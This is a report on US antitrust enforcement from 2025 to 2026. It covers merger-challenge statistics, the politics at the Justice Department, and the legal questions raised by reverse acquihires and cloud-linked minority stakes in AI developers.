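| – consent decrees | 0 | 5 |
| – deals dropped or restructured without a lawsuit | 26 | 8 |
| Actions as a share of reported deals | 1.58% | 0.90% |

Fiscal 2025 ran from October 2024 to September 2025, so its first few months were under the Biden administration. The number of lawsuits hardly changed. The fall came because companies dropped or restructured fewer deals under pressure, and the five consent decrees offset only a small part of it. The agencies say they tried to count only abandonments caused by antitrust concerns, so a stricter count may explain some of the difference.

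Other ways of counting make the break look smaller or larger. *Latest Annual HSR Report Highlights Continuity and Divergence Under Second Trump Administration* (Ciani-Dausch, Belin and Hart) counts seven settlements in fiscal 2025 and two the year before, apparently because it includes lawsuits that the parties settled later. Akin (2026) counted the agencies' publicly announced actions by calendar year and found 16 in 2025 and 17 in 2024.

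Settlements again typically require companies to sell part of their business. The FTC let the software company Synopsys buy Ansys for $35 billion after they agreed to sell several products for designing chips and optical devices. Ferguson wrote at the time that the agency should be very cautious about behavioral remedies, in which a company only promises to act in a certain way. A year later the FTC accepted one in a settlement with 365 Retail Markets, a maker of self-service kiosks for office snack shops. The company had to sell a competing kiosk business and, for ten years, let other companies connect to its software on fair terms. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) calls this a significant deviation from the administration's earlier position, though the promise was meant to support the sale.

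The FTC has also continued to challenge mergers in court. In January 2026 it stopped Edwards Lifesciences from buying JenaValve. They were the only two companies running clinical trials of a device to treat a leaking heart valve without open surgery, and no such device was yet on the market. The case shows that existing law can protect competition between future products when the evidence is as visible as a clinical trial. Software seldom has such visible evidence. The FTC lost its case against the merger of two makers of medical device coatings, though the companies still sold part of the business.

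Ferguson defended the decision to bring merger cases only in federal court, as the FTC did in the Henkel case. Arnold & Porter quotes him as saying that "no man ought to sit in judgement of his own case". He also wanted to avoid repeated constitutional challenges to the FTC's in-house court. In September 2026 he warned companies that resisting the change could make "your life more difficult", according to Law360's *FTC's Ferguson*.

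### Who decides at the Justice Department

The strongest evidence of political influence comes from the HPE case. HPE and Juniper were the second and third largest sellers of wireless networks for large organizations, and together with the leader, Cisco, they had more than 70 percent of the market. Juniper's North American share grew from 1.7 percent in 2019 to 10.7 percent in 2024, after Juniper bought a startup with AI tools for managing networks. HPE's chief executive described the startup's product to a colleague as "your biggest threat".

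According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026), lawyers in the Antitrust Division rejected HPE's settlement offers because the offers included too few structural remedies, and HPE then went to more senior DOJ officials, who soon agreed to terms. HPE would sell a networking business aimed at small companies and license some of Juniper's software to a competitor. News outlets reported that Gail Slater, who had led the division since March 2025, opposed the settlement, and that the department fired two of her deputies afterward. One of them, Roger Alford, said publicly that "cases are being resolved based on political connections, not the legal merits".

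Nineteen states and the District of Columbia objected, but Judge Casey Pitts approved the settlement on August 12, 2026. The law let him decide only whether the settlement was in the public interest, and he noted that the government could drop the case if he rejected it. He also observed that the division's staff may have advised against suing, so the leadership may have settled a weak case on reasonable terms, though that would not explain why HPE had to go around the antitrust lawyers to get those terms. The Daily Journal reported that Pitts credited the states with bringing the story to light and said they could still challenge the merger themselves.

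Slater left on February 12, 2026, less than a year after taking office. In late June, Stanley Woodward, the department's third-ranking official and one of the people HPE had met, took direct control of the division without an announcement, according to Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*. *Merger Suits Stall Under DOJ Boss Who Opposes Blocking Deals* (Sisco and Nylen, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said Woodward had called merger review largely a tax on dealmaking and had rejected at least two challenges that staff recommended. The department replied that he supports merger enforcement, including lawsuits, when appropriate.

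One of the deals in that article soon provided evidence for Woodward's side. Staff had prepared a suit against TransDigm's $960 million purchase of Stellant, a rival maker of military radar parts, and the Pentagon was worried about prices. Within a week TransDigm gave up the deal, and Woodward said in a statement from the DOJ (2026) that "our decision to put a stop to this deal" had protected taxpayers. Ten days later the department introduced its faster, "targeted" second requests, which Woodward said would save money and still protect consumers.

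Both agencies have also lost experienced staff. Quillian and Rutherford cite reports that the agencies froze hiring in early 2025 and withdrew offers to new lawyers, and A&O Shearman describes significant staff turnover that year. By April 2026 the FTC had only two commissioners, both Republicans. Having fewer staff would limit the number of cases the agencies could bring under any policy, and may make settlements more attractive than trials.

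### Technology mergers that cleared

Most large technology companies that reported a merger in this period were able to complete it.

| Deal | Value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Synopsys and Ansys | $35 billion | FTC settlement, May 2025 |
| HPE and Juniper | $14 billion | DOJ settlement, June 2025 |
| Google and Wiz | $32 billion | DOJ cleared it, November 2025 |
| Palo Alto Networks and CyberArk | about $25 billion | No challenge; closed February 2026 |
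| Getty Images and Shutterstock | – | DOJ cleared it without conditions, February 2026 |

Google bought Wiz, a cloud security company, while the DOJ was asking courts to break up other parts of Google's business. The Palo Alto deal combined a broad security company with a specialist in controlling access to sensitive systems. To challenge it, enforcers would have had to argue that Palo Alto would bundle the products to shut out rivals, which is harder to prove than harm from a merger of direct competitors.

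Getty and Shutterstock were direct competitors and the two largest sellers of stock photographs. Goodwin's lawyers attribute the DOJ's decision to allow the merger partly to AI image generators, which give buyers another source of pictures. The British authority approved the deal only on condition that Shutterstock sell its editorial business. The two decisions are fairly easy to reconcile because an AI image can replace a generic photograph of an office but not a news photograph of an election rally.

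### Return to normal, or retreat

Lawyers for companies mostly describe the past two years as a return to normal. Thompson Hine's *Antitrust MonTHly January 2026* (2026) calls it a shift back to a "more traditional, pre-Biden enforcement environment". Bloomberg Government's *Antitrust Settlements at Agencies Are Back in Play Under Trump* argues that settlements protect consumers at lower cost and that Biden's officials broke with past practice. The claim about past practice is right for settlements, since the agencies also settled most of their merger challenges in fiscal 2015, under President Obama.

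But they challenged 42 mergers that year, compared with 18 in fiscal 2025. Quillian and Rutherford's figures show that the rate stayed above 1.55 percent in fiscal 2017, the year Trump first took office, so a change of administration does not explain the low number. The number of challenges has so far not returned to normal, although the method has.

Some current and former officials worry that companies will offer less in settlements if they know the DOJ prefers not to sue, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized by PYMNTS. The concern is reasonable, and the HPE terms show what it might mean in practice. It applies less to the FTC, which has won two merger trials in 2026.

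Politics has also affected what the agencies ask for. When the advertising group Omnicom bought its rival Interpublic, the FTC made it promise not to steer clients' money away from publishers because of the publishers' political views. The FTC described this as preventing collusion between advertising agencies, but political views are not a usual concern in a merger case. Woodward openly defends political control. Law360's *DOJ Official Says Political Appointees Play Antitrust Role* reported that he said in September 2026 it would be "blatantly unconstitutional" for the Justice Department's leaders simply to defer to unelected officials. The Antitrust Division's leaders have always been political appointees, so the objection is to lobbying that bypasses them and their staff.

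State attorneys general have taken up some cases that federal officials declined, and the DOJ publicly criticized them for it in September, according to La República's *Departamento de Justicia critica impugnaciones legales de los estados* (2026). Law360's *Monthly Merger Review Snapshot* reported that by the start of October the states had settled their suit over Paramount's $110 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, and the DOJ was investigating Fox's $22 billion offer for the streaming company Roku. Colorado and Washington now require companies to send them merger filings too, which gives those states advance notice only of deals that federal law requires companies to report.

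## Since 2024: AI deals that license the technology and hire the staff

Some of the largest AI deals of the past three years are missing from the merger statistics because the companies did not report them. In these deals, called reverse acquihires, a large firm hires a startup's leaders and engineers and pays the startup to license its technology, but does not buy the company. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Nvidia have all made such deals since March 2024. Officials at both agencies have said they are suspicious of them, but no court has decided whether companies must report them.

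### Microsoft and Inflection

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, and the researcher Karén Simonyan started Inflection in 2022 to build Pi, a chatbot meant to be a supportive companion. Pi soon had more than a million users. Microsoft, Nvidia and other investors put in over $1.5 billion, and about a year after its founding the company was valued at more than $4 billion.

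In March 2024 Suleyman announced that he was leaving to run a new division, Microsoft AI. Simonyan and nearly all of the roughly seventy employees went with him. According to Fridman, Microsoft paid Inflection $620 million for a non-exclusive license to its technology and $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Inflection used the money to pay its investors, appointed new managers and began selling its technology to businesses.

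If Microsoft had bought Inflection's shares for the same $650 million, both companies would have had to file with the agencies and wait. The deal they chose gave Microsoft most of what a purchase would have: the team, the right to use the models, and protection from a lawsuit by the team's former employer. But Microsoft could not stop Inflection from licensing the models to others, as an owner could have.

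Inflection's deal was worth $650 million, about a sixth of the company's valuation and less than half of what investors had put in. It is therefore doubtful that Inflection fits Fridman's description of the startups in these deals as successful companies that were not desperate to sell. The low price may mean Inflection was struggling against larger laboratories, or that the investors still saw some value in the company that remained.

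Three foreign authorities examined the deal, and all treated it as a merger. The European Commission found that the deal included everything needed to transfer Inflection's position in AI models and chatbots to Microsoft. The Commission closed the case when the seven member states that had referred it withdrew their requests. Germany's authority said hiring the whole staff, together with the agreements on financing and intellectual property, amounted to a merger, but that Inflection did too little business in Germany for German law to apply. Only the British authority judged the deal's effects. It decided that Microsoft had acquired at least part of Inflection's business, but that this was unlikely to reduce competition substantially in Britain.

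### The later deals

| Deal | Reported payment | Who moved | What was left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | $650 million | Nearly all of about 70 staff | A company selling AI technology to businesses |
| Amazon and Adept, June 2024 | Undisclosed | The founders and almost two-thirds of the staff | A much smaller company |
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | The founders and 30 employees | A separate company |
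| Amazon and Covariant, August 2024 | $380 million | The founders and about a quarter of the staff | A "zombie" startup, according to a whistleblower |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | The chief executive, a co-founder and the research team | A business that Cognition bought the same month |
| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | About $20 billion | The founder, the president and the core engineers | A company offering AI computing over the internet |

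All the licenses were non-exclusive. (Meta also hired the chief executive of Scale AI in June 2025, but it bought 49 percent of the company, so that deal was partly a minority investment.)

Judging by the prices, the startups were in quite different situations. Adept's investors only got their money back, which fits a startup that had failed to find a profitable business. Google paid Character.AI nearly three times its $1 billion valuation. OpenAI had tried to buy all of Windsurf, which made an AI coding assistant, at a valuation of $3 billion. Google paid $2.4 billion for the license and the people it wanted. Cognition, another AI coding company, bought the rest, according to Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026), three Democratic senators who asked the agencies to investigate. Windsurf's product therefore went to a competitor of Google's, but without the team that had developed it.

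Nvidia's deal with Groq is the largest of these and the most likely to matter for competition. Nvidia dominates the market for the chips that developers use to train AI models. Groq designed chips for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests. Supporters say these chips use far less energy for inference than Nvidia's general-purpose chips. The senators cite a McKinsey forecast that inference will account for more than half of AI computing by 2030. Most accounts put the price at $20 billion, but Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) gives $17 billion. Both figures are far above the HSR reporting thresholds.

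### What counts as an acquisition under the HSR Act

The price matters only if the buyer acquires something the act covers. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, lists three categories in its comments to the agencies.

- **Voting securities** are mainly shares that let their holder vote for a company's directors. Microsoft and Nvidia bought none in these deals.
- **Non-corporate interests** are stakes in partnerships and similar businesses. They count only if they give the buyer control, usually through a right to at least half of the profits.
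- **Assets** include factories, brands and patents, and most of the dispute is about this category.

Whether a license counts as an asset depends on what the seller keeps. If a startup grants an exclusive license to make and sell a chip it has designed, nobody else may use the design, including the startup, so the license has much the same effect as a sale. Under a non-exclusive license, the startup can still make the chip and license the design to the buyer's rivals. The FTC office that handles HSR filings has long held that a non-exclusive license is not an asset, regardless of the price, according to HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026). A $20 billion non-exclusive license therefore does not need a filing, even though a $600 million exclusive one may.

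In guidelines issued in 2017, the agencies said they would review a license as a merger if it was exclusive in practice, even if the contract called it non-exclusive. HSF Kramer, a law firm generally skeptical of applying the HSR Act to these deals, accepts that this could happen if a startup dissolved after granting the license. Inflection did not dissolve, but it stopped pursuing its old plan, so an agency could argue that Microsoft was the only company still using the technology for its original purpose. That argument would be harder to make about Groq as long as it keeps running its own service.

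In 2013 the FTC widened the definition for one industry by deciding that some drug patent licenses are asset acquisitions even if the patent's owner keeps a right to manufacture for the licensee. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 2015 and accepted that the FTC may write rules for a single industry. The ruling is useful precedent for a rule about AI, but it has two limits. A drug company that grants such a license gives up the right to sell the drug to anyone else, whereas Groq may still license its technology to Nvidia's competitors. The court also relied on a doctrine of deference to agencies that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024.

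Hiring another company's employees requires no filing, even if they are its most important ones. CCIA points to Section 6 of the Clayton Act, which says human labor is not "a commodity or article of commerce", and concludes that labor cannot be an asset. It also argues that combining two steps that need no filing does not create a duty to file. CCIA relies on FTC staff letters from 2008 and 2020, but by its own description those letters dealt with pairs of licenses, not a license combined with the departure of most of a company's staff.

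### When a structure counts as avoidance

HSR Rule 801.90 applies to deals that companies structure "for the purpose of avoiding the obligation to comply". The agencies disregard the structure and apply the HSR Act to the substance of the deal. An agency therefore has to show both that the companies meant to avoid a filing and that the deal was in substance a reportable acquisition.

The question of purpose may pose the greater risk for Nvidia and other buyers. In 2020 FTC staff described a "but for" test, which considers whether the companies would have chosen the same form if they had not needed to file and wait. A legitimate business reason does not protect them if the benefit they wanted came from avoiding the wait. Yet speed is the usual explanation for these deals. *Acquihires and Labor Markets* (McKee and Alhorr, 2026) describes a May 2026 panel at which Laura-Lucia Richter of Google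 called speed the main business reason. Ryan Quillian of Covington said that the absence of a filing and waiting period adds to the appeal. Richter also mentioned the long examination of a company's books and contracts that precedes a purchase. Saving that time is a benefit unrelated to the HSR Act, so the agency would need internal documents showing which delay the buyer wanted to avoid.

Past cases show that the question of substance is harder for the agencies. In the 1980s, some investors arranged for banks to buy shares for them, so that neither the investor nor the bank appeared to own enough to have to file. Donald Trump paid $750,000 to settle one of these cases in 1988. In 2016, Toshiba needed to sell its medical equipment business before its financial year ended on March 31, which was too soon for a merger review. Canon paid Toshiba $6.1 billion for a non-voting share and options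 on the business, while a new company bought the voting shares for a token price. Canon then filed, waited for clearance, and took control in December. The agencies argued that Canon had in effect owned the business since March, because it would have borne any loss in the business's value.

The arrangements in these cases all hid or postponed an ordinary purchase of shares. HSF Kramer argues that a reverse acquihire is different because it involves no hidden agent and no later takeover of the company. It also points out that companies may lawfully price a deal just below the reporting threshold, even if their only reason is to avoid a filing, because the resulting deal is in fact smaller. If Nvidia holds only a non-exclusive license, a wish to avoid review does not turn that license into an acquisition.

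HSF Kramer compares the rule to tax law and cites Judge Learned Hand, who wrote that people may arrange their affairs to keep their taxes low. The comparison can also help the other side, because Hand ruled against the taxpayer in that case on the ground that the arrangement had no economic substance. The firm acknowledges this in a footnote.

The HSR Act allows a civil penalty for every day a violation lasts, but past penalties have been small. Canon and Toshiba paid $2.5 million each, a combined 0.08 percent of the price of their deal. The same proportion of a $20 billion deal would be about $16 million. A fine that size would not discourage a company that wanted to move quickly, so the main effect of a successful case would probably be to make later buyers file and wait.

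### Whether know-how is an asset

Fridman avoids the question of exclusive licenses. She thinks a rule aimed only at licenses would be too easy to get around. If the agencies had counted non-exclusive licenses worth more than $133.9 million, Microsoft could have paid Inflection $100 million for the license and $550 million for the promise not to sue, and Inflection's investors would have received the same amount.

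Fridman argues instead that the buyer acquires the startup's know-how and business information, which its employees carry with them. The agencies already treat these as assets when they settle merger cases. Their orders have required companies to sell know-how, goodwill and technical information along with plants and brands, and a 2019 order involving the distributor US Foods defined business information to include the "unwritten knowledge of employees". Fridman reasons that if a company can sell know-how under an order, another company can acquire it. She also cites a 1990 letter in which the FTC treated a purchase of only intangible assets, including trade secrets and know-how, as covered by the HSR Act. A federal court held in 1960 that "acquire" and "assets" are broad, practical terms in Section 7.

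Fridman's best evidence is the payment to the startup. A company that only wants engineers can offer them higher salaries and pay their employer nothing. She compares the license fees with published AI licensing deals, which range from $500,000 to $50 million a year, and with the largest up-front fee for a drug license as of 2018, $240 million. As she notes, the AI figures are a rough guide, since they come from licenses for data rather than software. Even so, it is hard to explain why Microsoft would pay $620 million for the non-exclusive use of models whose developers it was hiring anyway, unless the payment also bought the startup's cooperation.

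The settlement orders are weaker support than Fridman suggests. In those cases the seller agrees to hand over a working business, and the know-how comes with it. As she acknowledges, no such order has defined employees as assets. A startup cannot sell its engineers' general skill, which it does not own, but it does own its trade secrets and may have contracts that limit where its employees can work next. CCIA says that these deals typically release employees from such restrictions. An agency would probably do better to argue that the buyer acquired those secrets and contract rights than that it acquired people. It would then have to show that the secrets and rights were worth more than the reporting threshold. In the Inflection deal, the companies assigned $620 million to the license and $30 million, far less than that threshold, to the promise not to sue.

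Critics reply that treating know-how as an asset would make it harder for workers to change jobs. Quillian points out that the FTC says it supports labor mobility, so challenging a deal in which employees leave for better pay would be awkward for the agency. Fridman answers that her rule would apply only when the buyer also makes a large payment to the startup, and that a reporting requirement does not ban the deal. This is a fair answer for ordinary hiring. A filing could still delay engineers who wanted to move as a group, but usually for only a month.

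The practical objection is more serious. The law firm Davis Polk's *Antitrust agencies request public comment new changes HSR form and reporting* warns that a rule covering acquihires and non-exclusive licenses could produce many filings for ordinary business. CCIA argues that companies need objective tests they can apply before a deal closes. Under a duty to report anything that "functionally resembles" an acquisition, they could not be sure which deals to report.

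Fridman suggests considering the size of the payment, the share of the workforce that moves, and whether the buyer takes over the startup's earlier work. A cutoff at half the workforce would have covered the Inflection and Adept deals but missed Covariant, so she advises against setting a minimum share. She would also consider how well the remaining company can compete. But that requires a prediction, and it may take months after the deal to see whether a startup has changed direction. The size of the payment is the only one of her factors that companies can always know in advance.

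### The companies' defense

Companies and their supporters say that a reverse acquihire leaves the startup free to compete because it keeps its technology and can license it to anyone, including the buyer's rivals. CCIA calls the deals a "soft landing" for startups that cannot grow on their own, with their engineers moving to firms that have the money and computers to use their skills. It also warns that making these deals harder would reduce early investment in startups because investors would have fewer ways to get their money back.

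This defense is fairly convincing for Adept, whose investors made no profit, and possibly for Inflection. It is less convincing for Windsurf, which had attracted another large bidder, and for Groq, whose technology was worth about $20 billion to Nvidia, the leading company in its industry. Nvidia called the Groq deal "a prime example of the American system working as designed". Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, notes that this defends the outcome but does not explain why Nvidia chose that structure.

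The freedom to license technology to others may also be worth less than it appears. In a March 2026 letter to Nvidia, which HSF Kramer quotes, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal argued that Groq's license would lose value for other companies because Groq would innovate more slowly without its key employees. A chip design goes out of date within a few years unless somebody improves it, and most of the people who could improve Groq's now work for Nvidia. A good test of the defense will be whether Groq or a new licensee brings out competitive new chips.

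Some evidence about employees supports the companies. Christopher Stanton, a Harvard economist on the May panel, said that people who join a firm through an acquihire are about 25 percent more likely to leave in a given year than people it hires directly. A large firm is therefore less likely to be able to keep talent away from rivals for long. But these departures would not help a startup that had already lost its team, unless the people who left came back or started a new competitor.

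Employees who stay behind often do badly. Fridman reports that their shares in the startup may become nearly worthless, and that the risk of being left out could discourage people from joining startups. Stanton expects employment contracts to change so that employees share in the proceeds of such deals. That may well happen, but these contracts would protect only the employees, not the startup's customers.

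### What the agencies have done

The FTC began investigating the Inflection deal in 2024 but had published no findings by May 2026. It also made informal inquiries about Adept after senators wrote to it in July 2024. By May 2025, the DOJ was examining whether Google had structured its Character.AI deal to avoid review. In their February 2026 letter, the senators urged the agencies to block or reverse any such deals that broke the law.

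Officials have become more outspoken since January 2026, when FTC chairman Ferguson said the agency was "beginning to look very closely at how these things work" and might issue guidance. He added that no single rule would fit every deal, according to Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire*. Meador, the other commissioner, worried that firms might hire talent to keep it from rivals. He called this "buy and kill, but for ultra-skilled labor" in a speech quoted in WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry*. WilmerHale suggested that companies consider keeping a written record of why they decided not to file, so at least some corporate lawyers take the risk seriously.

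In March, Omeed Assefi, then the acting head of the DOJ's Antitrust Division, called acquihires a "red flag", according to Torys' *US antitrust regulators concerned with “acqui-hiring” in the tech sector* (2026). A senior FTC official said the deals clearly amount to acquisitions of assets, according to Koenig's *FTC Official Says 'Reverse Acquihires' Come With 'Risk'* (2026). Koenig's *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule* (2026) reports that a week later the FTC's top antitrust official said they appear designed solely to avoid reporting. If companies had to accept both FTC officials' statements, the agencies could apply Rule 801.90 to these deals. But the statements are opinions, and they conflict with the FTC's long-standing position on non-exclusive licenses.

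The agencies seem to recognize the difficulty. Their request for comments on the HSR form that month also covered unreported deals that have "the practical effect of eliminating a market participant". Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FTC and DOJ Launch Joint Public Inquiry Into HSR Act Premerger Notification* (2026) lists licenses combined with reverse acquihires among the structures that concern the agencies. Changing the rules would be safer than suing over old deals, since companies would know in advance what to report. But it would be slow, with no new rules taking effect before 2027, according to the Global Legal Post.

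CCIA argues that no change is needed, because the FTC has studied the question twice and found no general harm to competition. But one of those studies, the 2021 review of unreported technology acquisitions, did not look at effects on competition, so it cannot show that the deals were harmless. CCIA's stronger argument is that the agencies can investigate and sue without a filing. As of May 2026, when CCIA wrote, the agencies had brought no enforcement action against a reverse acquihire.

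The most serious step so far is the DOJ's inquiry into whether Nvidia structured its deal with Groq to avoid antitrust review, which *The New York Times* revealed on September 9, 2026. The department opened the inquiry soon after the companies announced the deal in December 2025, and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information. Stanciuc writes that the department could seek fines but is unlikely to make Nvidia undo the deal, and that the case would be difficult because a non-exclusive license does not transfer control of a company. Woodward, who has reportedly been reluctant to challenge mergers, would also have to decide whether to sue.

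A private lawsuit may reveal some of the same facts. Two former Groq stockholders have sued the company's directors and a former officer in Delaware, according to Law360's *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'*, alleging that the defendants handed Groq's technology and engineers to Nvidia without a stockholder vote or an effort to get the best price. Delaware companies normally need a stockholder vote to sell substantially all their assets, so the judge may have to consider whether Groq in effect sold its business. A ruling that it did would make it harder for Nvidia to argue that it acquired no assets, though it would not bind a court in an HSR case.

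## Minority stakes and cloud contracts between large firms and AI developers

Large technology firms also invest in AI developers that keep their staff and continue to run their own businesses. Microsoft holds a minority stake in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Amazon and Google hold minority stakes in Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. All three also sell computing power to the developers they invest in and offer their own AI models.

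### Influence without control

Ordinary shares carry votes for a company's directors, but a company can also issue non-voting shares with a claim on its profits. Convertible notes are loans that the lender can later exchange for shares. In a partnership or a limited liability company (LLC), an investor may have a contractual right to part of the profits. These three arrangements give the investor a stake in the developer's success but no power to choose its managers.

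An investor with a minority stake usually gets its influence from the other terms of the deal. It may get a board seat, or an observer seat, whose holder attends board meetings but cannot vote. The most important term is often a contract for computing power, because a developer that cannot train or run its models has nothing to sell. If the contract is exclusive, the developer cannot buy computing power from anyone else.

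The investor may also require the developer to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud service or chips, an arrangement known as circular spending. Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion and the developer promises to spend $4 billion on the cloud company's servers. If running those servers costs $2.4 billion, the cloud company has in effect paid $2.4 billion for a $4 billion stake. The developer gets computing power it needed anyway. But an investor without data centers would have to pay the full $4 billion for the same stake, and a rival cloud company might have to offer capital as well as servers to win the developer's business.

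### The FTC's study of three partnerships

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about their partnerships. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study business practices without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. The companies supplied their contracts, their analyses of how the deals affected competition, and records of how the partners worked together. FTC staff described the results in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). They withheld confidential details and often the companies' names, so readers frequently cannot tell which partnership a finding concerns.

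| Partnership | Reported investment | Developer's reported cloud commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, before Amazon's second $4 billion investment |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Amazon and Google held non-voting shares. Microsoft had a right to part of OpenAI's profits, up to a reported cap of $92 billion. It also had an observer seat on OpenAI's board until July 2024. One person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years.

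Some terms limited how a developer could compete with its investor. At least one developer could not release a new model before offering it on its partner's cloud, and could not sell a substantially better version directly to customers.

The partners also shared a lot of information. At least one cloud company saw its partner's weekly revenue trends, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's output. Another described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. In return, developers got help from the cloud companies' engineers, access to their business customers, and discounts sometimes much larger than those advertised.

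Staff raised three concerns. The cloud companies might keep scarce computing power and talent from other developers. One cloud company had written in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed AI chips for short periods. The cloud companies' partners might find it hard to leave because of the spending commitments and because software written for one company's chips may not run on another's. OpenAI was apparently still moving to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after agreeing to do so. Finally, the cloud companies could use their partners' confidential information to build competing products.

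The two Republican commissioners supported publication but dissented from the part about these concerns. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that a quick study of five companies could not support broad conclusions, and advised readers to skip that part or read it "with tremendous skepticism". But he wanted the FTC to make sure large technology firms do not control AI innovators to weaken competition from them. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared his objections and suggested studying whether such contracts could restrict free speech.

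Their objection is fair about access to computing power, since staff had collected no evidence from other developers. It is weaker about confidential information, because the companies' own documents showed them sharing it, although the documents do not show that a cloud company used the information to harm its partner. Ferguson became FTC chairman a few days later, and the law firm Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) said it was uncertain how much the study would matter under the new administration.

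### What investors must report

If a large firm invests $5 billion in an AI developer, its duty to file under the HSR Act depends on what it buys.

| What the firm gets | Does it normally have to file? |
|---|---|
| Voting shares in a corporation | Yes, before the purchase, even for a small percentage of the company |
| Non-voting shares | No |
| Notes or shares that convert into voting shares | Not at the purchase, but before the conversion |
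| 49 percent of the profits of an LLC | No |
| 50 percent of the profits of an LLC | Yes, because the HSR Act treats this as control |

The rule on conversion means that the agencies may first see an investment years after the two companies began working together.

A firm can also buy up to 10 percent of a company's voting shares without filing if it does so solely for investment, meaning it does not intend to take part in the company's basic business decisions. The FTC has long regarded competing with the company, or having a representative on its board, as a sign that an investor is not passive. In 2016 the investment fund ValueAct paid $11 million to settle charges that it had relied on this exemption while trying to influence a merger between two companies whose shares it held. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell AI models, so they would have trouble using the exemption to buy an AI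 developer's voting shares, though they do not need it for non-voting shares.

Section 7 is broader than the HSR Act because it covers the purchase of any part of a company's stock, voting or not. It exempts purchases made solely for investment, but only if the buyer does not use the stock to reduce competition. The closest precedent is a 1957 Supreme Court decision about du Pont's 23 percent stake in General Motors. Du Pont had bought the stake nearly forty years earlier and supplied about two-thirds of General Motors' paint. The Court inferred that du Pont had used its stake to win that business and held that the purchase violated Section 7.

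A cloud company that owns part of an AI developer and supplies its computing power is in a position similar to du Pont's. But du Pont's shares had votes, and a developer may use its investor's servers because it prefers them. To win, the government would probably have to show that the arrangement kept other cloud companies or developers from competing.

A stake in a rival can also weaken the investor's reasons to compete, as the agencies point out in their 2023 guidelines. Suppose Google wins a customer from Anthropic and gains $100 in profit, while Anthropic loses $100. If Google owns 13.4 percent of Anthropic, it bears $13.40 of the loss as a shareholder, so its net gain is $86.60 and it would still want the customer. With a 49 percent stake, it would gain only $51 and might not spend much to win the customer.

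Section 8 of the Clayton Act bars the same person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations above a certain size, and the government does not have to prove harm. The agencies also apply the ban to a firm that sends a different representative to each board. The statute does not mention board observers, although they hear much of the same information as directors.

Section 8 also has exceptions for small overlaps. One applies if the competing sales make up less than 2 percent of either company's total sales. Microsoft's revenue was about $198 billion in fiscal 2022, so under this exception it could have sold nearly $4 billion of products that competed with OpenAI's while sharing a director. The shared director, Reid Hoffman, left OpenAI's board in 2023 to avoid potential conflicts of interest.

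### Meta and Scale AI

Scale AI prepares and labels the data that developers use to train models. Its customers included Google and OpenAI, which compete with Meta. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49 percent nonvoting stake in Scale. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta with a few colleagues to lead its AI work but kept his seat on Scale's board. Scale distributed the money to its shareholders.

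Meta did not have to file for its investment in Scale because its shares carried no votes. Staying below 50 percent would have avoided a filing if Scale were an LLC, but Scale is a corporation. Even a tenth of its voting shares would have cost Meta nearly $3 billion, far above the reporting threshold.

Section 7 still applies to the deal, and an agency could challenge it by arguing that Meta might learn what its competitors were working on or get Scale to serve them badly. Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale that year, but within days of the deal it was reportedly preparing to move the work elsewhere. OpenAI also said it was winding down its work with Scale. These reactions show that customers took the risk seriously and that they had other suppliers. A developer that can replace Scale within a few months is harmed only temporarily and does not lose an essential supplier.

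Although Wang is an executive at Meta and a director of Scale, Section 8 would probably not help the agencies, because Meta does not sell data labeling. They would have a better case under Section 7 if they presented the stake, the hiring and the board seat as one transaction. Together, these gave Meta a large share of Scale's future profits, its leader, and ongoing access to its plans.

### The investments in December 2026

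In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which must balance a stated public purpose against its owners' profits. Microsoft's right to capped profits became a stake of about 27 percent. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held about 26 percent but kept the power to appoint all the corporation's directors. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's purchases of computing power, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In February 2026 OpenAI announced investments of $50 billion by Amazon, most of it conditional, and $30 billion by Nvidia.

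Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) takes its figures mainly from the prospectus.

| Investor | Money invested | Stake after the listing | Anthropic's minimum spending with the investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $18 billion | 14.6% | $110 billion by April 2036 |
| Google | About $33 billion | 13.4% | $121.3 billion by July 2033 |

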